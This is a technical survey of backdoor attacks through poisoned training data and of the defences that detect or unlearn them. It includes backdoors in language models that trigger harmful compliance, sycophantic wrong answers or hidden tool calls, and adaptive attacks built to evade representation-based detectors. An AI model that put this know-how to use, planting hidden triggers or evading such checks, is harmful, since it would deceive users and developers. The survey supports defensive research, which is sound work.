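# Training-time defences that suppress backdoors learned from poisoned data

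## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine learning model behaves as the attacker wants. In an early example, spammers padded their messages with innocent words, users marked the messages as spam, and spam filters learned to associate those words with spam too.

Some data poisoning makes a model worse at its job, which its owner can notice. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning that leaves ordinary performance intact. It plants a hidden rule, the backdoor, that makes the model produce the attacker's output when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a question or a slight distortion of a photograph. A training-time defence changes the training procedure to try to produce a clean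 model even if the data contains such poison.

### One backdoor from start to finish

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network reads 99.5% of these digits correctly. To poison the data, the researchers copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where ordinary images are always dark, and changed the copy's label, for example from 1 to 5. They then trained the same network on the originals and the copies together, in some cases after adjusting settings such as the batch size to make training converge.

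They did this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. On ordinary test images, the poisoned networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's. On test images with the bright pixel, the poisoned networks gave the attackers' label at least 99.91% of the time. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on new, ordinary images, and all of these networks would have passed that test.

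The procedure also worked on photographs of American road signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note in place of the pixel. The poisoned detector classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

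In the digit example, the bright pixel is the trigger and the label 5 is the target, the label or behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, or M/N for M poisoned examples in a training set of N. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model produces the target, and clean accuracy is the accuracy on untriggered test inputs. An attacker wants both to be high. A defender tries to bring the ASR near zero while keeping clean accuracy where it would have been without the poison.

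Ordinary training produces the backdoor without any further help from the attacker. Training searches for the parameters θ that make the loss, a measure of the gap between the model's predictions and the labels, as small as possible over the whole dataset. If D_c is the clean part of the data and D_b the poisoned part, the loss splits in two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\Big]$$

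Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, call the first sum the clean task and the second the backdoor task. Standard training minimises both together, because nothing in the formula marks a label as false. If the training data contains a correctly labelled 1 and a copy of it with the bright pixel and the label 5, a network can fit both examples only by using the pixel, since the strokes are identical. The pixel is then a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the training labels but isn't what the task is about. Networks usually fit the backdoor task much faster than the clean one, and some defences exploit this difference in speed.

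Clean data helps plant the backdoor because its contrast with the poisoned data singles out the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made the classifier label test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the first network could fit the poisoned images by classifying the shapes 0 to 4 as 7s, without relying much on the patch. Once the clean versions were added, only the patch distinguished the images labelled 7 from the rest.

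### The attacks that defences face

Gu and colleagues changed the labels of the images they poisoned, which makes theirs a dirty-label attack. A person looking through the data can catch such an attack by noticing, for example, a 1 with the label 5. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. This is harder because the network can fit those labels from the natural features of the class, without the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Narcissus* that on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, an arbitrary trigger worked in a clean-label attack only when about 70% of the target class carried it.

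Researchers test defences against a fairly stable set of attacks. The simplest dirty-label attack, now called "BadNets", adds a fixed patch to an image and changes its label. Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, faintly mixes a whole second picture k, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the image x to produce αk + (1 − α)x, and gives the result the target label. The attacker can keep α small in the training data, where someone might inspect the images, and raise it during the attack, because a stronger blend succeeds more often.

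The Trojan attack, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) described in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, computes its trigger from an already trained model. The attacker selects a few internal neurons, adjusts the pixels inside a small stamp until those neurons activate strongly, and retrains the model to connect them to the target. The original attack needs none of the model's training data. Li and colleagues, like others who test training-time defences, use Trojan as an ordinary poisoning attack on part of the training set.

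*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the entire image very slightly according to one fixed, smooth warping field, instead of adding a pattern. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones erred on 28% of the images in the WaNet test, against 7.7% or less for four earlier triggers. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%. The attacker in this paper controls training as well as data. Networks trained on the warped images alone picked up pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so Nguyen and Tran used that control to train also on randomly different warps with correct labels, until only the chosen warp activated the backdoor.

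Two of the usual attacks are clean-label, meaning they poison images without changing their labels. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes one of them, SIG, which adds a weak signal to images of the target class. For digits the signal is a brightness ramp from left to right, and for road signs it is a sinusoidal stripe, v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m), where j is the pixel's column, m the image width, f the frequency and Δ the strength. SIG needs more poisoned samples than attacks that change labels, which can succeed with 1–4% of samples corrupted. On digits, SIG weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the signal.

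Narcissus makes clean-label attacks much more effective when little data is poisoned, by optimising the trigger to point towards the inside of the target class. The attacker needs some examples of that class and some loosely related public images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger photograph benchmark, Zeng and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training data, and the model then classified 85.81% of triggered test images as the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72% at the same poisoning rate. The trigger behaves much like a real feature of the class, and they argue that attempts to remove it reduce accuracy before they succeed.

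### Backdoors in language models

The same method works on text with few changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example using fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. The model is trained to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Quito"). In a fraction of the examples, the attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the reply to agree with the user. When a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the resulting model still answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the trigger phrase is present. Here the ASR is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the wrong suggestion. It is near 100% for a working backdoor, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

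A backdoor can also make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger followed by harmful answers. The model still refused harmful requests in general but complied when the trigger was present. The refusals in the mixture play the same role as the clean digits in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, since they leave the trigger as the only thing that predicts a harmful answer.

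Triggers in text can take many forms besides a fixed phrase. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists single misspelt characters, rare words, whole sentences, grammatical constructions and styles. One of its examples is an exam question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English. A defender who searches the data for a suspicious string will not find a trigger like this.

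### How much poison an attack needs

Planting a backdoor often takes very little poisoned data. Chen and colleagues attacked a face recognition system whose dataset contained about 600,000 images. Around 50 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% when the trigger was a pair of glasses, and 115 gave an ASR above 80% when the trigger was a faint blended picture. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that four of six common attacks came close to 100% ASR with only 0.5% of the images poisoned (250 of 50,000).

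Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, on up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) at the standard data size. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger, and a few hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Attacks had long been described by the percentage of data poisoned, which looked reassuring for large language models because an attacker who needed 0.1% of a corpus would need more poison for a larger one.

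The attack's success was measured by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly degraded, and the increases at the end of training exceeded 200. Larger models see more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects appear to cancel. In fine-tuning, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

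The figure of 250 does not hold for every backdoor, though. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in their from-scratch models would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean data alone slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. *SilentCall* (2026) covers a more complicated behaviour, a hidden tool call (a request that the model sends to outside software) in an AI agent built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor reached an ASR of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

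Clean data can help the attacker if it resembles the poisoned data and is mixed with it. In the main experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German, even with many more training steps. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% of them were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. Someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

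### What a backdoor changes inside the model

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before it, a_{i−1}, and computes a new vector

$$a_i=\phi(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i),$$

where W_i and b_i are learned weights and φ is a simple non-linear function. The entries of a_i are the layer's activations, and the whole vector is the model's representation of the input at that layer. The final output depends on the input only through the last hidden vector, a_L.

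A working trigger must therefore change an image's representation a_L enough for the output layer to choose the target. If an image and its triggered copy had the same a_L, the network would give them the same output. Their activations must also differ at every earlier layer, because each layer's output determines everything after it.

Some of Gu and colleagues' digit networks had first-layer filters that responded to the trigger and apparently to nothing else. Their road-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. To check that these neurons carried the backdoor, they amplified the neurons' input weights 20-fold and then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. The amplification lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

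The difference that the argument from a_L guarantees can be subtle, and a clean model may already represent it. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an emotional tone as the trigger. In one task, with 364 of about 36,400 instructions poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 98.25% on four language models. A clean model's representations already separate emotional and neutral versions of the same instruction into different clusters, so the poisoned data only has to link that distinction to a new behaviour.

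### What the defender controls and does not know

The original attacks give the attacker different powers. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the attacker trains the network for a customer, so the customer cannot change the training procedure to prevent a backdoor. Training-time defences address the scenario of Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker can only slip examples into the data, perhaps as an insider on a data collection team, and somebody else does the training. Attackers have ample opportunity to do this when models learn from the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training corpus. This share of Dolma is more than a thousand times the share of poisoned data that was enough to backdoor their largest model.

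Li and colleagues assume that the defender has full control of training, including the loss function, the learning rate and when to stop, but does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate, or whether the data is poisoned at all. A defence must therefore do little harm when the data is clean. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes it as standard to assume that the defender also has a small trusted set of clean examples. In practice there is often no such set, so a method that works without one is more useful.

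The same review sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Before training, the defender can clean the dataset. The filter has to be nearly perfect, because Li and colleagues found that strong attacks such as Trojan can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, and some attackers design their examples to get past filters. After training, the defender can inspect or repair the finished model without having taken part in training it, but the rule is already in the weights, and the defender has to remove it without knowing what triggers it. Nearly 60% of the approaches that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, and 33% act during training. A defender who acts during training can use both the suspect data and the model's changing representations, and can intervene before the backdoor has formed.

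## Detecting poisoned examples from a model's internal representations

The oldest representation-level defence relies on a triggered input having a different representation from its clean copy. The defender trains an ordinary model on the suspect data, records the representation of every training example, and checks each class for a second group of representations. If there is one, the defender deletes the examples in it and trains a fresh model on the rest. The poisoned examples stand out because the first model learns the backdoor. In the digit example from the previous section, images labelled 5 would split into genuine 5s and altered 1s.

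### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and sort them by label. They reduce each class's activations to ten dimensions, because distances between points become less informative in high dimensions. Then they split each class into two groups with 2-means clustering, which assigns each point to the group whose centre is nearest.

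Clustering always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one is poison. The quickest check is the groups' relative size. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. A second check is the silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups are more distinct. No clean class scored above 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

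The most reliable check was to train another model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If the cluster consists of altered, mislabelled 1s, the new model will mostly classify them as 1s. The defender divides the number of examples classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The check works only if the poisoned examples have false labels. Clean-label poison belongs to its labelled class, so the new model would tend to classify it as labelled.

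On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found every poisoned film review in a set where the attackers had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. It still worked when a class had natural variety, with 99.9% accuracy after the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They suggest that the network has to learn the difference between the poison's original class and the target class, but does not need to learn differences within a class.

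These were easy cases, with conspicuous triggers and at least 10% of the target class poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two groups do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let R(x) be the representation of example x at a late layer. For each class, the defender does the following:

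1. Compute the mean representation R̂ of the class and subtract it from every example's representation.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, of length one, along which the class varies most.
3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned examples the defender expects in a class.

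The defender does not know which class the attacker targeted, so they remove some examples from every class. They then train a new network from scratch on the rest.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose a class has 100 examples, 10 of them poisoned, and the trigger shifts the poisoned representations by a distance d along one direction. Both groups also have random noise with variance 1 in every direction. If ε is the poisoned share of the class, the variance along the shifted direction is

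$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2 = 1+0.09\,d^2.$$

With d = 5, the variance along the shift is 1 + 0.09 × 25 = 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so v points along the shift. After centring, the clean examples lie around −0.5 along v and the poisoned ones around 4.5. Removing the 15 highest-scoring examples will almost always remove all ten poisoned ones, along with about five clean ones.

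With d = 2 the variance is only 1.36. The groups lie around −0.2 and 1.8, and they largely overlap. Even a defender who knew the right direction would catch only five or six of the ten poisoned examples by removing 15. The direction is also harder to find, because with 100 examples and a few dozen dimensions, the variance along some directions of pure noise will exceed 1.36 by chance, and v will probably align with one of those.

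Tran and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction, the method separates the groups whenever the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. In the example, that requires d of about 7.7. The condition is stricter than necessary for d = 5 because it covers any noise distribution. Less poison is also harder to find. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, the guarantee would need a shift of about 24.5.

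The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In the main runs, adding 500 poisoned images to a class gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90–100%. Removing the images with the highest scores left at most seven of the 500, and the retrained networks gave the target label about as often as a network trained on clean data. In the worst run with 250 poisoned images, 57 survived the filter, but these were too few to plant the backdoor, and the ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels.

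### Robust statistics and SPECTRE

In the example, the noise was the same in every direction, but real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean examples also had a variance of 9 along a direction unrelated to the trigger, such as the lighting in the photographs. The top singular vector would then align with the lighting direction, and the method would miss a shift of d = 5.

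Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this happens often. They put a single-pixel trigger on pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer. With 500 such images, the method of Tran and colleagues cut the ASR to 0.4%. With 250, the ASR was 88.0%, against 89.0% with no defence. With 125, the method raised the ASR from 62.7% to 83.4%, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place.

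SPECTRE whitens the representations, rescaling them so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction and a shift caused by the trigger stands out again. But the defender has to estimate the clean data's variance from a mixture that includes the poison. If the defender estimated it from all 100 examples in the earlier calculation, whitening would also shrink the telltale variance of 3.25 to 1, removing the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators of the mean and covariance, which stay accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt.

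These estimators need far more data than one class provides, since the representations have 4,096 dimensions and there are only 5,000 clean images per class. SPECTRE first projects the representations onto the k directions in which they vary most, with an automatic rule to choose k. After whitening, it scores each example h̃ by

$$\tau=\frac{\tilde h^{\top}Q\,\tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right),$$

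where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, poison included. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length of h̃ divided by k, which weights all directions equally. An infinite α gives the squared projection on the top direction alone, as in spectral signatures. The researchers use α = 4, so that the score still works when an attacker spreads the poison over several directions by using several partial triggers.

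Across 15 attacks with pixel or stripe triggers, the attack success rate after SPECTRE was at most 0.4%. Much of this performance came from the robust covariance estimate. In a test with 125 poisoned images that used a single-pixel trigger, the method removed none of them without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 124 with whitening based on the robust estimate. The researchers set the number of removals from the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know, though they report that the results are not sensitive to this choice.

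### Triggers that cover the whole image

Li and colleagues compared activation clustering and spectral signatures with their own method, which isolates suspicious examples by their training loss. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and counted how many of the 1% of images each method ranked most suspicious were poisoned. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did well on the BadNets and Trojan attacks, whose triggers are small patches. They did poorly on Blend; SIG; Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image; and CL, a clean-label attack that adds both noise and a patch to the images. Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image produce confusing representations in which neither method can identify the poison.

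The test comes from the developers of a competing method, and its poisoning rate puts these detectors at a disadvantage. Both require poisoned images to be a small minority, but if the attacker relabels 10% of CIFAR-10, the target class receives about 5,000 of them, roughly as many as its clean images.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) later compared detectors using much less poison, with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the data. It found that a better detector can often still find the signal. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each detector removed. SCAn is a statistical test for whether a class is a mixture of two groups. The last two rows show attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to evade detection.

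| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Dynamic | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| CL | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Blend | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |

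SPECTRE found nearly all the Blend images that activation clustering and SCAn missed entirely. Removing most of the poisoned images may not remove the backdoor. In the Dynamic row, spectral signatures removed 87.8% of them, leaving about 18, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 72.4%. When the dataset contained no poison, the method discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

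### Attacks that keep the two groups mixed

All these detectors assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form distinct groups in the representations of a model trained on them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that nobody can detect poisoned examples without some assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

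There were early signs that the spectral method could fail. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it against a clean-label attack that poisoned 100 of the 800 images in the target class. The test specified which class to examine and let the method flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it flagged about half.

Qi and colleagues, with no control over training, try to break the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's representations. They start from two explanations of why the examples normally separate. First, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so the model learns a very strong signal for it. Second, the model can fit the poisoned examples with a shortcut that ignores the rest of the image, so training doesn't push it to represent them like the clean ones.

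Some backdoor attacks can make poisoned examples harder to detect from a model's internal representations. The attacker leaves the correct labels on some of the images with the trigger, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the target and the model has to combine it with other features of the image. This would normally weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint and varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger during the attack.

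Without a defence, the attack success rate was 76.5% for the Blend version and 97.5% for the patch version. After SPECTRE and retraining, it was still 69.0% and 94.8%. The correctly labelled images and the faint, varied triggers both helped the attack evade SPECTRE. Against the Blend version, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison when the attackers left out the correctly labelled images, 28.0% when they left out the faint, varied triggers, and only 6.9% when they used both.

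The Blend version of these attacks succeeds less often than ordinary Blend, which reached 89.0%. The attacks also become easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grows, and with 1,000 they lose much of their stealth. Qi and colleagues, who knew which images were poisoned, still found some difference when they drew the best straight boundary between the poisoned and clean images. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, but a detector with better information might still find the poison.

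### Newer detectors

Later detectors mostly use more layers or more information. For language models, *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores. The first measures how far an input's representation lies from those of clean examples, using the three layers that best separate the classes. The second adapts spectral signatures to the differences between the representations at successive layers. It divides the largest singular value of these differences by the sum of all their singular values. A high ratio means that one direction dominates the changes, which the researchers treat as a sign of a trigger.

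The detector's average AUC was 98.13% on text classification with four models, including Llama and Qwen models with about 3 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Hu and colleagues also report that the detector withstood attacks that try to make the representations look normal. However, they poisoned 20% of the training data, more than 60 times the rate that Qi and colleagues used. The defender also needs a small set of clean examples. The method screens inputs to a finished model, although the scores could in principle be applied to training data.

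Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few examples that an expert has checked. In their main tests, these are 20 clean CIFAR-10 images, two per class, and two confirmed poisoned images. They compute representations with a network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, so the poison cannot influence the representations. Each remaining training image gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of confirmed poison among the checked images, with each checked image weighted by its similarity to the image being scored. The defender removes images that score 0.5 or more.

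SAGE was tested on Narcissus and on three versions of Wicked Oddities, a clean-label attack that selects the images of the target class that are most useful to poison. Each attack poisoned 500 images and had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90–94% without a defence. On the three Wicked Oddities attacks, activation clustering left the ASR at 89–94% and SPECTRE left it at 56–90%, while SAGE lowered it to 27–46% and kept clean accuracy at 94% or more. On Narcissus, the older methods lowered the ASR further than SAGE did. Activation clustering reduced it to 4.3%, compared with 13.1% for SAGE, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.2% with activation clustering and to 92.8% with SAGE.

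FLARE, a detector that examines every hidden layer, had the lowest attack success rate on all three Wicked Oddities attacks (7–10%), but it discarded so much clean data that the resulting models were only 46–55% accurate.

A backdoor with an ASR of 27–46% still works, and SAGE needs proof that particular images are poisoned, which most defenders lack. An attacker who expected this defence could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that a confirmed example would be less useful for finding the rest.

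## Isolating poisoned examples while the model trains

Activation clustering and the other detectors described so far examine a model's representations after training. A defender who runs the training can also observe how quickly the model learns each example. The loss on an example falls as the model gives its label a higher probability, and it usually falls first on poisoned examples. Several defences use this difference to separate poisoned examples from clean ones before the final model is complete.

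### Models learn strong backdoors before the real task

Li and colleagues ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned, and trained a small image classifier on each poisoned dataset in the ordinary way. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they recorded the average loss on the poisoned and the clean images. Under all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images dropped much faster in the first few epochs. Under six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on the clean images was still falling steadily. The loss on the poisoned images dropped faster for attacks with a higher success rate. In a separate test with BadNets, it also dropped faster when a larger share of the data was poisoned.

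Clean images differ from one another, and a network needs many epochs to fit the difficult ones. Poisoned images usually carry an added pattern that always comes with the same label, so the network can quickly fit nearly all of them by learning one rule. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that a network learns slowly either works less well or needs more poisoned images.

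The effect was weaker for SIG, the clean-label attack that adds a faint stripe, and for FC (Feature Collision) and LBA (Latent Backdoor Attack), which manipulate the representations of the poisoned images as well as their pixels. Under these attacks, the loss still fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, but it took more than two epochs to approach zero. SIG leaves the labels correct, so a network can partly fit its images from their natural features. CL also leaves the labels correct, but the loss on its images fell as fast as under the dirty-label attacks, probably because its added noise makes the natural features harder to use.

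Li and colleagues found that stopping early and deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work as a defence. Although the average loss on poisoned examples is low, some still have a high loss, and a strong attack can succeed with the few dozen that the filter misses. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by about the twentieth epoch many clean examples have a low loss too. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, poisoned images made up only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss at that point.

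### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the defence that Li and colleagues built on this observation, first widens the gap artificially. For the first 20 epochs it replaces the usual loss ℓ with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

which they call local gradient ascent. The threshold γ is 0.5. While the loss on an example is above 0.5, the sign is +1 and training proceeds as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign becomes −1, and the next training step pushes the loss back up. Since ℓ is the cross-entropy, −ln p(y|x), a loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Clean examples therefore hover around that level and never become easy. Poisoned examples fall so fast that they escape below the threshold and stay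 there.

At the end of this stage, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% without local gradient ascent. Precision was also 100% on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, and on a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same precision, although 1.5 made training less stable. Li and colleagues got similar results from flooding, an existing remedy for overfitting that uses the loss |ℓ − b| + b. This is as expected, because flooding has the same gradient as local gradient ascent when applied to each example separately.

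With 10% poisoning, the 500 isolated images are a tenth of the poison. The other 4,500 remain in the part of the data that ABL treats as clean, and they are more than enough to plant the backdoor. The second stage therefore uses the isolated set D̂_b to undo the backdoor instead of merely discarding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

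The first term trains the model normally on the remaining data D̂_c. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the labels of the isolated examples. The isolated examples have the same trigger and target as the 4,500 that ABL missed, so breaking the link between trigger and target for the isolated examples also breaks it for the missed ones.

Li and colleagues compared gradient ascent with ten other ways to use the same 500 images, including shuffling their labels, adding noise to them, and deleting them and retraining from scratch. Gradient ascent reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 3.04%, while the other ten left it at 99.9% or higher. When they isolated 20% of the data instead, so that far less poison could remain, retraining from scratch did nearly as well (11.21%).

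In the experiments in "Anti-Backdoor Learning", the model trained on the full poisoned dataset for 60 epochs between isolating the suspected examples and unlearning the backdoor. This recovered the clean accuracy lost during local gradient ascent, but it also let the model learn the backdoor thoroughly. Gradient ascent on the isolated examples then removed the backdoor in the last 20 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

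### How well ABL works

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, compared with 83.55% for the undefended models and 89.12% for a model trained on clean data. When the dataset contained no poison, ABL reduced accuracy only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%. Neural Attention Distillation, the best of three earlier defences that repair a finished model, left an average ASR of 20.40% and needs some trusted clean data.

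The three attacks that networks learned more slowly, SIG, FC and LBA, were among the easiest to remove, and ABL reduced their ASR to below 0.1%. It did worst on the Composite Backdoor Attack (29.81% ASR), which builds its trigger from ordinary image features, followed by Dynamic (18.46%) and Blend (16.23%). Networks learn Dynamic and Blend within two epochs, so learning speed alone does not predict how well ABL works. Li and colleagues suggest that Blend is hard to isolate and unlearn because its trigger mingles with the background and resembles patterns in clean images.

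They also increased the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after ABL.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan | 3.2% | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend | 8.6% | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic | 13.4% | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

At 50% poisoning, 500 isolated images countered the effect of about 24,500 other poisoned images, but the models' clean accuracy was only 61–71%. At 70%, the defence failed against the Blend and Dynamic attacks. Li and colleagues remark that nobody should train on such a dataset.

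ABL's fixed isolation rate is a weakness at low poisoning rates, which matter more in practice. If CIFAR-10 contained only the 150 poisoned images (0.3%) that Qi and colleagues used to test detectors, at least 350 of the 500 images that ABL isolates would be clean, and the model would unlearn them too. Li and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 1%.

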